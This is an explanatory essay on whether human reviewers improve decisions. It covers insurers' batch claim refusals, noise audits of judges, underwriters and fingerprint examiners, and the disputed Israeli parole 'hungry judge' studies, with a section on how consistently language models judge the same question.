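# Does a human in the loop make decisions better? The evidence on fatigue, time pressure, status and organisational interest

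## What a human in the loop is supposed to add, and how to tell whether it does

A human in the loop is a person who must judge or approve a decision before it takes effect. Courts, hospitals and insurers use them in decisions about liberty, treatment and money, and lawmakers increasingly require one when a computer has proposed the result. Psychologists, economists, accident investigators and medical researchers have found mixed evidence for the usual assumption that a person's involvement makes the decision sounder.

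In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, declined to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna used software to check whether it accepted the diagnosis on each claim for the procedure billed. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, and the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds a case on more than 300,000 refusals over two months of 2022, or roughly 100 hours in total.

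Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It told CBS News that the software checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them, so nobody goes without treatment. A spokesperson says in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that the process "is not powered by AI". Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit go forward but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

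If the reporting is right, Cigna's procedure was nominal review, which exists on paper but leaves the reviewer without the time, information, authority or motive to change the result. Many states require a company doctor to review any refusal on medical grounds, but a signature is evidence only that the doctor took part, not of what the doctor looked at.

### Where a person can stand in a decision

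The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter was a final approver, someone who must agree before a decision proposed by another person or a system takes effect. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although only a test could have detected one. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Both of these later doctors were hearing appeals, and people in that role see only the cases that somebody contests. Cigna expected patients to contest about 5% of such refusals.

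A person can also be the sole decider, like a judge who sets bail without a risk score. A monitor watches a system that acts by itself and may step in, as the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle does. An auditor re-examines a sample of finished decisions, often too late to help the people in the sample, though the findings can still be used to change the process. Only the sole decider and the final approver are strictly in the loop, because decisions can take effect without monitors, auditors or appeal hearers.

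*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or change a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study results in aggregate and then retrain or redesign the system. It judges both by how much they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not count as a benefit.

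American insurance laws tend to make the human a final approver. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may refuse a claim as medically unnecessary, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a survey by a health-policy research group. From January 2027, Georgia will bar AI from issuing a refusal before a qualified person has reviewed the case, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Some states add an auditor's role. California requires periodic checks of a tool's accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect one at any time. But Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off without specifying what that means. Such a rule does not by itself prevent people from signing off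 on cases in batches.

### Why anyone wants a person there

The most common reason for keeping a human in the loop is that a person may catch a machine's mistakes. A related reason is that the person may have information the machine lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, uses one notation to describe both this second reason and its main difficulty. A tool predicts from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the judge can see but the data omit, such as signs of remorse, and ε is cues with little or no bearing on the question, including the defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue. Adding a person adds both U and ε, so the decision improves only if the useful part of U outweighs the damage from ε and from any mistakes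 in how the judge combines the information.

There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a human in the loop. One is responsibility, since someone should answer for a refusal and software cannot. Another is respect for the people affected. Van Terheyden complained of "a clinical decision being second-guessed by someone with no knowledge of me", and his complaint would have been fair even if the refusal had been correct. Accuracy figures cannot settle whether people are owed a hearing or a named decision-maker, but they do help show whether human oversight achieves what it is meant to. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which leaves them mostly there to take the blame.

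### Measuring decision quality

Decision quality is how accurate and consistent a decision process is, and how much harm its errors cause, assessed over many cases. A single outcome is weak evidence of quality, because a judge can have excellent grounds for releasing a defendant who then misses his court date.

Measurement is easiest when the correct answer is later known for every case, as when follow-up shows which patients had the bleed a doctor was looking for on a scan. Researchers can then count the errors in each direction and weigh them by how much harm they do. The share of correct answers is not enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group in which fewer than 5% reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be useless there, even though it would be right more than 95% of the time.

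For some decisions, such as the sum awarded in damages or the length of a sentence, no later event reveals the right answer. Researchers can still measure consistency by giving the same file to several people, or to one person twice, and treating the disagreement as noise, meaning unwanted variation. Agreement is limited evidence that the judgements are right, because ten judges who agree may all be too harsh. Error that runs in the same direction across cases is bias, and consistency checks cannot detect it when everyone shares it. Researchers can also compare decisions with those of an expert panel that re-decides old cases against written rules, though this benchmark is only as reliable as the panel.

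Bail decisions give only partial feedback. A judge who releases a defendant learns whether the defendant returns to court, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. It also distorts any model built on such records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model learns about people whom a human has already screened, while the court must decide about every defendant.

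Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. This goes wrong if judges detain people partly for reasons the record leaves out. Every method of filling in these outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026). Randomly assigning cases to judges helps because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases show how some of the defendants strict judges detain would have behaved.

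Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a cleaner way to compare a judge with and without advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised which cases came to the judge with a risk score and a recommendation on cash bail. Some invented numbers show why this works:

- Without the score, the judge releases 750 of 1,000 defendants without cash bail; 600 return to court and 150 do not.
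- With the score, the judge releases 760 of another 1,000; 620 return and 140 do not.

Wrongful releases fall by 10. Needless bail orders can't be counted directly, because nobody sees how those defendants would have behaved without bail, but the change in their number can be calculated. Defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, so each group has about the same number, N, who would have returned if released. The judge imposed bail needlessly on N − 600 of them in one group and N − 620 in the other, a fall of 20 whatever N is. Errors therefore fall by 30 per 1,000, though the total in each group remains unknown. The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

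In the 1,891 real cases, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had seen it, but the rate of misclassified defendants stayed the same. Advice can change decisions without improving them, so agreement between person and machine does not measure the quality of decisions.

Appeals are another skewed sample. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance programme for older people. It reports that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refused requests for advance approval in 2019, and that insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those refusals. That reversal rate overstates how often refusals were wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*,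 an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), used a random sample from one week of June 2019 and estimated that 13% of refused requests met the coverage rules. Successful appeals were about 6% of all refusals, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals reached fewer than half of the mistakes implied by the audit. The comparison is rough, because the audit covered only 15 large insurers and some reversals reflect paperwork that arrived late.

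Reversal rates also depend on whether someone else reviews the reviewer's decision. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the reversal rate on appeal was 67% in Medicare Advantage, where an independent body automatically reviews any refusal the insurer upholds. The rates were 47% and 43% in two markets without automatic independent review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully.

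### Sensitivity and threshold

Two reviewers can make the same number of mistakes for quite different reasons. Sensitivity is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, here wrong refusals and right ones. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes, this refusal is wrong". Take 1,000 proposed refusals, of which 130 are wrong, and four imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals stopped (hits) | Wrong refusals let through (misses) | Right refusals overturned (false alarms) | Right refusals confirmed |
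|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 130 | 0 | 870 |
| Wants strong evidence of error | 65 | 65 | 44 | 826 |
| Acts on slight evidence of error | 96 | 34 | 139 | 731 |
| Tells the cases apart less well | 65 | 65 | 139 | 731 |

The correction rate is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer puts right. For the reviewer who wants strong evidence, it is 65 of 130, or 50%. The wrongful override rate is the share of right proposals that a reviewer turns into wrong ones, which for the same reviewer is 44 of 870, or 5%. Psychologists often summarise sensitivity as d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The reviewer who wants strong evidence and the one who acts on slight evidence both have a d′ of about 1.6. They distinguish right proposals from wrong ones equally well and differ only in how much evidence they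 need before overriding. The last reviewer is less sensitive, with a d′ of about 1.0.

Signing everything is right 87% of the time, and acting on slight evidence only 83%. Whether signing everything is the better policy depends on how much losing a valid claim harms a patient and how much paying an invalid one costs the insurer, so no statistic can set the threshold for acting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about bail, where strict judges accept more needless detention than lenient ones in return for fewer crimes by people on release.

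Real disagreements are seldom just differences in threshold. In the New York bail records that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues analysed in 2018, the stricter judges' extra detentions came from across the range of predicted risk, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount. If those judges had simply had a lower threshold for detention, the extra people they detained would have been the next riskiest.

Each of the four pressures in the title could affect either quantity. Fatigue may dull a reviewer's attention or leave them with less energy to depart from a proposal, making them more likely to sign it. People under time pressure gather less evidence before they answer. Rank affects what information reaches the decision. For example, a nurse may notice a mistake and keep quiet, or speak up and be ignored.

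An organisation's interest can shift the threshold and influence what people look for, even if no one lies. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. ProPublica found that when Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, they expected about 17,800 more refusals a year and savings of about $2.4 million. Rest might restore a reviewer's sensitivity, but it wouldn't change a threshold that comes from a savings target.

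### What each kind of study can show

Repeat-judgement studies directly measure how much judgements of the same case vary, and researchers can run them without knowing the right answer. They miss errors that all the judgements share. Professionals may also be more or less careful when reading a paper file for researchers than they are at work.

Field records come from real decisions with real stakes, often in large numbers. But cases rarely arrive at random, so a change in decisions over the day may reflect a change in the cases. Researchers also can't tell from the records what the decision-maker was trying to do. A judge who jails a low-risk offender may be punishing a serious crime, not predicting anything. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

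Researchers can isolate a cause with an experiment, but they lose some realism. In a 2018 comparison by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool. But they got immediate feedback on their answers, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in later studies without it. Laboratory participants also tend to get tidy, relevant facts, while a judge gets a stack of reports. Field trials such as the one in Dane County avoid many of these problems, but they are rare, and a result from one county and one risk score may not hold elsewhere.

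Accident investigators can reconstruct who knew what, who spoke and who listened in more detail than any dataset provides. But they start from failures. No report mentions the junior officer who stayed silent on a flight that landed safely, so inquiries can establish how something happens but not how often. Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

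Pooling many studies makes an estimate more precise but does not correct flaws in the studies themselves. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools and found small falls in incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the team rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

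## Studies that give experts the same case twice

An organisation can find out how much its experts disagree by giving several of them the same file. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, call this a noise audit and describe how they ran one at two financial firms:

1. Managers wrote a few realistic case files of the kind their staff handled every day.
2. On a single day, the staff each put a dollar value on two to four of the files. They worked alone and did not know that the test was about consistency.
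3. The researchers took every pair of answers to a case, divided the gap by the pair's average, and averaged the results into a noise index.

If two people quote $7,600 and $12,400, the gap is $4,800, the average is $10,000 and the index is 48%.

Executives at the two firms expected an index of 5% to 10%. The average was 48% at the first firm, where about 70 people took part and no case scored below 34%. It was 60% at the second, where about 50 people took part. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

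In 2021 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a book, also called *Noise*, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. It gives different numbers because it reports medians from an insurance company. The median gap between two underwriters, who set the price of a policy, was 55%, according to extracts on Econlib. For claims staff it was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The 2016 article doesn't specify what its two firms sold, so readers can't match the two sets of figures exactly. It also doesn't name the firms or print the case files, so outsiders can't check whether the files left out something the staff normally rely on.

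### Bias, noise and total error

Suppose the right premium for a policy is $100,000, and five underwriters quote $90,000, $100,000, $110,000, $120,000 and $130,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The bias is the average error, 10. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. The deviations are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and their squares average 200, so the noise is about 14. The squares of the errors themselves average 300, which is 10² + 200:

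mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds for any set of judgements. Each error is the bias b plus a deviation d, and (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d². The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term averages to zero.

If the firm halves the noise, noise² falls from 200 to 50 and the total error falls to 150, compared with 200 if it removes the bias instead. Halving the noise therefore reduces the error more here, even though the average quote stays $10,000 too high. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman suspects that noise does more damage than bias in many situations. An audit cannot settle whether he is right, because measuring bias requires knowing the right answer.

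The equation also assumes that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size and is the same in both directions. But an insurer may lose far more by quoting too little than by quoting too much and losing the customer. Even so, these errors don't cancel out. When Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organisation what errors of 15% in either direction would cost, the answers added up to billions a year.

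### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Some experts are harsher than others across the board, and some are harsher only about certain things. Two imaginary judges sentence the same two offenders, in years:

| | Fraud | Robbery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge B | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Judge B is two years harsher on average. This is level noise. Each judge's average is one year from the joint average of six, so level noise² is 1. Adding a year to both of Judge A's sentences and taking a year off both of Judge B's removes it, but the judges still disagree. Judge A now gives 3 years for the fraud and 9 for the robbery, and Judge B gives 5 and 7. What remains is pattern noise, which comes from judges responding differently to particular cases. Each adjusted sentence is one year from the average for its case, so pattern noise² is also 1. The total, system noise², is 2, following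 the formula in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the idea to cancer doctors:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary conditions, such as tiredness or a rushed afternoon. If Judge A would have given the fraudster three years on another day, the difference between the two sentences is occasion noise. Researchers can separate it from the rest of pattern noise only by showing the same person the same case again.

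An organisation can reduce level noise by telling its harshest and most lenient staff how they compare with their colleagues. This does little to reduce pattern noise, because staff with the same average severity may still disagree about most cases.

### Judges and asylum officers

In autumn 1979, interviewers visited 264 US federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. A card described each offender with seven facts about a bank robbery or a fraud, including the criminal record, the sum involved and whether the offender pleaded guilty. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed answers from 208 of the judges, who gave an average of 84 months in prison. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison time, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly because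 judges responded differently to the same fact. Differences over how seriously to take fraud compared with robbery alone accounted for 11.7% of the total variance.

Pattern noise was therefore at least as large as level noise. The judges saw each card only once, so some of the 34% may be occasion noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein returned to this survey for their book. They estimated that the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*.

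In a 1974 study with fuller files, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent judges in one federal circuit the presentence reports from 20 real cases. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the harshest and most lenient sentences for one offender were more than 17 years apart. Some judges sentenced drug traffickers relatively leniently and white-collar offenders harshly, while others did the opposite.

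Asylum records show similar differences in real decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American adjudicators who worked in the same office and heard applicants of the same nationality. One judge at the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved none of their Chinese applicants and others approved up to 68%.

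No two of these adjudicators decided the same case, so part of the gap may come from differences in the cases. But the offices did not generally assign applicants to adjudicators by the strength of their claims, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 83 percentage points. Grant rates can also hide disagreement, because two officers who each approve half of their applicants have the same rate even if they would approve opposite halves of the same group.

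### The same examiner, seven months later

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a mark from a crime scene and a print from a known person come from the same finger, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs and knew which ones matched.

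The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". Examiners repeated only 69% of match decisions on comparisons they had rated difficult, against 92% on easier ones. Ulery and colleagues conclude that examiners were mostly changing their minds about whether a borderline print held enough information to decide, which in signal detection terms is a shift in threshold.

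Much of the disagreement between examiners reflected inconsistency in examiners' own decisions. On pairs that didn't match, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as with another examiner's. The time between the two decisions made little difference. When judging whether a mark was usable at all, examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions days later and 89.7% seven months later.

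False matches were rare. Examiners made six in the first test, and none of the four that the researchers retested happened again. Missed matches recurred more often. Examiners repeated the mistake in 68 (30%) of the 226 retested cases where they had wrongly ruled out a match. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. Having the same examiner look again therefore catches many errors, though fewer than an independent check by someone else.

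Most of the examiners in this test were volunteers, and police laboratories have further checks. Other professions may do worse. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated twice how long the same task would take, and whose estimates differed by 71% on average.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

If an expert judges the same case differently on different occasions, a formula that copies the expert's judgement without that inconsistency may predict better. To build one, a researcher records the expert's judgements on a set of cases and uses regression on those judgements, with no data on actual outcomes, to find how much weight the expert seems to give each fact. The researcher then applies those weights to every case.

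Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Their judgements correlated weakly with the actual diagnoses, at 0.28 on average, and the formulas that copied them did slightly better, at 0.31. Robyn Dawes found a similar gain, from 0.19 to 0.25, when a formula copied a university admissions committee's predictions of how graduate students would do.

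Dawes then tried formulas with random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the sensible direction. They scored 0.30 on Goldberg's patients and 0.39 on the students. Weighting every fact equally did better, at 0.34 and 0.48. Applying almost any sensible weights in the same way every time was enough to beat the experts, so the copied formulas' advantage did not depend on the experts' particular weights.

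The lens-model equation, which psychologists use to take judgements apart, shows when this happens. It gives the correlation r between an expert's judgements and the outcomes:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the recorded facts. G is how closely the expert's weighting of those facts matches that formula, and Rs is how consistently the expert applies their own weighting. C is the expert's skill at picking up what the formula misses, such as a meaningful combination of symptoms or something outside the file. A formula that copies the expert's weighting is perfectly consistent but lacks C, so it scores G × Re.

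If G, Re and Rs are all 0.8 and C is zero, the expert scores 0.51 and the copy 0.64. The expert matches the copy only when C reaches about 0.36. A person with useful private information can therefore beat the copy, but needs a lot of it to make up for ordinary inconsistency.

In a 2008 meta-analysis of lens-model results from 249 task environments, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth found that statistical models of judges did better on average than the judges, though not in all conditions. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from this research that inconsistency usually limits human judgement more than cognitive bias does.

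### Averaging several judgements

Organisations that want to keep human judgement can average it. The errors of independent judges partly cancel out, so the average of n judgements has a noise variance of noise²/n. The bias stays, because everyone shares it:

mean squared error of the average = bias² + noise²/n

The underwriters above have a bias² of 100 and a noise² of 200, so a single judgement has an expected squared error of 300. Averaging two judgements reduces this to 200, averaging four to 150, and averaging ten to 120. Averaging more judgements cannot reduce it below 100, because the bias remains.

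Averaging helps less if people tend to make the same mistakes. When the correlation between any two judges' deviations is ρ, the noise variance of the average is noise² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With a ρ of 0.3, averaging four underwriters' judgments reduces the noise variance from 200 to 95, compared with 50 if their deviations were independent.

In the first fingerprint test, the 72 examiners missed 8.8% of true matches. If a second examiner's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would miss the same match about 0.8% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate 1.7%, about a fifth of the rate for one examiner. Their estimate is higher than 0.8% because some prints mislead everyone.

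The method depends on the second examiner not knowing what the first decided. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of three colleagues forecasting inflation. They will differ widely if they write their answers down, but drift towards the boss's number if the boss speaks first. For the same reason, a final approver who reads a proposed decision before forming a view adds less than a second independent judgement would.

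Discussion does not always reduce disagreement either. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, and went through two rounds of a structured procedure that included discussion. Noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities they estimated, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

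TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* warns that differences between judges are not the same as unwarranted disparity, since justice requires discretion. The judges in Clancy and colleagues' study disagreed about what punishment is for. Given a young first offender who had helped in an armed bank robbery, 39% mainly wanted to deter others and 25% to rehabilitate him. In about half of the 16 cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest terms, and those who wanted rehabilitation gave the shortest.

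These are defensible positions, and calling the result "error" assumes that judges in the same court should give the same sentence. But even if two judges have good reasons for different sentences, the offender can't choose between them, and the years in prison depend on which judge was free that day. Congress responded to such findings in 1984 by setting up binding sentencing guidelines, which became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its old level and that the judges were happier.

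When field records show experts deciding differently, private information may explain some of the difference. An asylum officer, for example, may notice something in an interview that no database records. Private information can't explain differences in a noise audit, because everyone judges the same file. But it could make an expert's real decisions better than the audit suggests.

Paper cases also leave things out, and judges may fill the gaps with different assumptions. Clancy and colleagues treat their percentages as indications only, because a real case offers more than seven facts. They also cite earlier research in which people deciding sentences and parole relied on no more than about five factors. Partridge and Eldridge's judges had full presentence reports and still disagreed by years. Studies on paper can't show whether judges would agree more after a live hearing, because they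 had more relevant facts, or less, because they were also influenced by the defendant's manner and the lawyer's performance.

The most serious limit of an audit is that it can't detect a bias everyone shares, so an organisation that only reduces noise may make the same mistake more consistently.

### Asking a language model twice

A language model, unlike a formula, may give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 American appeals on which the judges had split into questions and asked three models of the time which side should win. They asked each question 20 times in the same words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found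 no unsound analysis in them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, much as the judges had.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are more consistent in some tests, though not perfectly. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had models compare pairs of research proposals, then compare them again with the order of each pair reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its choices and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), small changes to style and punctuation flipped about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, while informal wording flipped 12% of a Llama model's.

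Variation in AI models' ratings closely parallels human noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) separates this variation by source. One model may mark more severely than another, as a harsh judge does, or rank the same answers differently. The same model may also give different ratings from run to run, which resembles occasion noise in people.

Models often agree with one another more than people do. In the test of research proposals, the two models gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, while two human annotators did so 44% of the time. But how much models agree depends on the question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on a measure of integrity, and differences between the texts accounted for only 13% of the variance in scores. Nearly all the rest depended on which model did the scoring.

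A model can also be consistent but wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured answers because of their position on the page.

In law, people may disagree about what counts as an error. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test, already taken by 61 federal judges, on which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, and the judges 52% of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party, so sympathy doesn't explain the judges' answers. Posner and Saran accept that some judges may have been using discretion that the law allowed, or putting justice ahead of the formal rule. If so, not all of the judges' other answers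 were errors.

Asking a model the same question several times reduces the effect of random variation in its answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put the same comparisons to two small models 50 times each and found that it took 11 votes, on average, for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. But rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Averaging over several wordings can correct for that, but adding votes on one wording can't. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that repeated runs don't remove the effect of choosing a particular model. An agency that replaced a hundred officers with one model would eliminate the differences between officers, but any bias in the model would apply to every applicant.

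## Field records of decisions across the working day

Tiredness could explain why one person judges the same case differently on different occasions. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions makes later ones worse or more dependent on defaults, the answers people give when they look no further. Courts and clinics record the time of thousands of decisions, so researchers can check whether decisions change during the day. The most famous result comes from Israeli parole hearings, but re-examination has reduced the estimated effect. The most careful test, on a Swedish health helpline, found no effect of the size the researchers were looking for.

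### The parole hearings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days. Most of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat, which split the day into three sessions.

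The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the meal, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire as they make decisions and fall back on refusing, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing did seem to be less work, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4. The written rulings were also nearly twice as long when the prisoner won.

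The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session than at the end. When the researchers showed 16 parole board members three possible patterns, 15 said the order of cases made no difference, and none picked the right one.

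The study's comparison is valid only if the prisoners heard late resembled those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order of cases depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose when to eat without knowing the next case.

### Lawyers, long cases and an implausibly large effect

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked at the hearings and got a different account, summarised in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022). The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those without a lawyer made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

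Those figures can't account for the whole pattern, because even if every session opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, the approval rate would fall by 20 percentage points, not 65. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the order of cases still mattered when they controlled for legal representation. They didn't report whether the effect got smaller, and they had data on the prisoners' prisons for only five of the 50 days.

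Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce almost the same graph. Suppose the judge has a rough time limit for each session, can guess from the amount of paperwork whether the next case will be long, and avoids starting a case that would make her late for lunch. Favourable rulings take longer, so she disproportionately puts off cases she would have granted.

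By Glöckner's figures, a judge with five minutes left in a session could still fit in 12% of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling and 46% of those that don't. Out of 100 randomly chosen cases, 36 deserve a favourable ruling and 64 don't, so about 4 of the first group and 29 of the second would fit. Only about 13% of the cases she could still start would therefore succeed, although her standards haven't changed. The long case she postponed then opens the next session and raises the approval rate there.

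Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph because few sessions ran that long. This may have made the fall look larger. Glöckner also simulated a judge who can't guess how long a case will take and stops once she has run over time. The pattern disappeared in this simulation, but a drop of roughly 15% returned when he left out the last 5% of cases and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before.

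As the psychology blog Mind Hacks points out, Glöckner's simulation shows that time management could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the judges were unaffected by irrelevant factors. Whether time management did produce the pattern depends on how much the judges could tell about the next case, and Danziger and colleagues say that the judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared.

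The effect is also suspiciously large. Researchers often measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.8 is large. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96. According to Chatziathanasiou, the psychologist Daniel Lakens compares this to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. Lakens argues that society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45" if hunger affected people that strongly.

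This is a good reason to think that something besides tiredness contributed to the fall, but tiredness may still have contributed. The supplement to the original paper shows a smaller fall in approvals, of about 45 points, when the graph covers 80% of the cases in each session instead of 95%.

### New data from the same setting

Two of the original researchers and two colleagues collected 804 further parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and this time kept the last cases of each session (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*). Approvals fell from about 60% to around 30%, equivalent to a d of about 0.7. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate the advantage of an early hearing at up to 20 points.

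They analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and concluded that legal representation didn't explain the fall. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges aiming for a certain session length were the main cause. A weaker version of the effect has therefore survived the two best-known objections, but no independent team has confirmed it.

It remains unclear how the order of cases was set. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues said that it depended on when lawyers arrived. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. People interviewed by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that the board heard cases prison by prison. If the officials are right, the order itself affected the rulings. Otherwise, late cases may have been weaker in ways that the files don't show.

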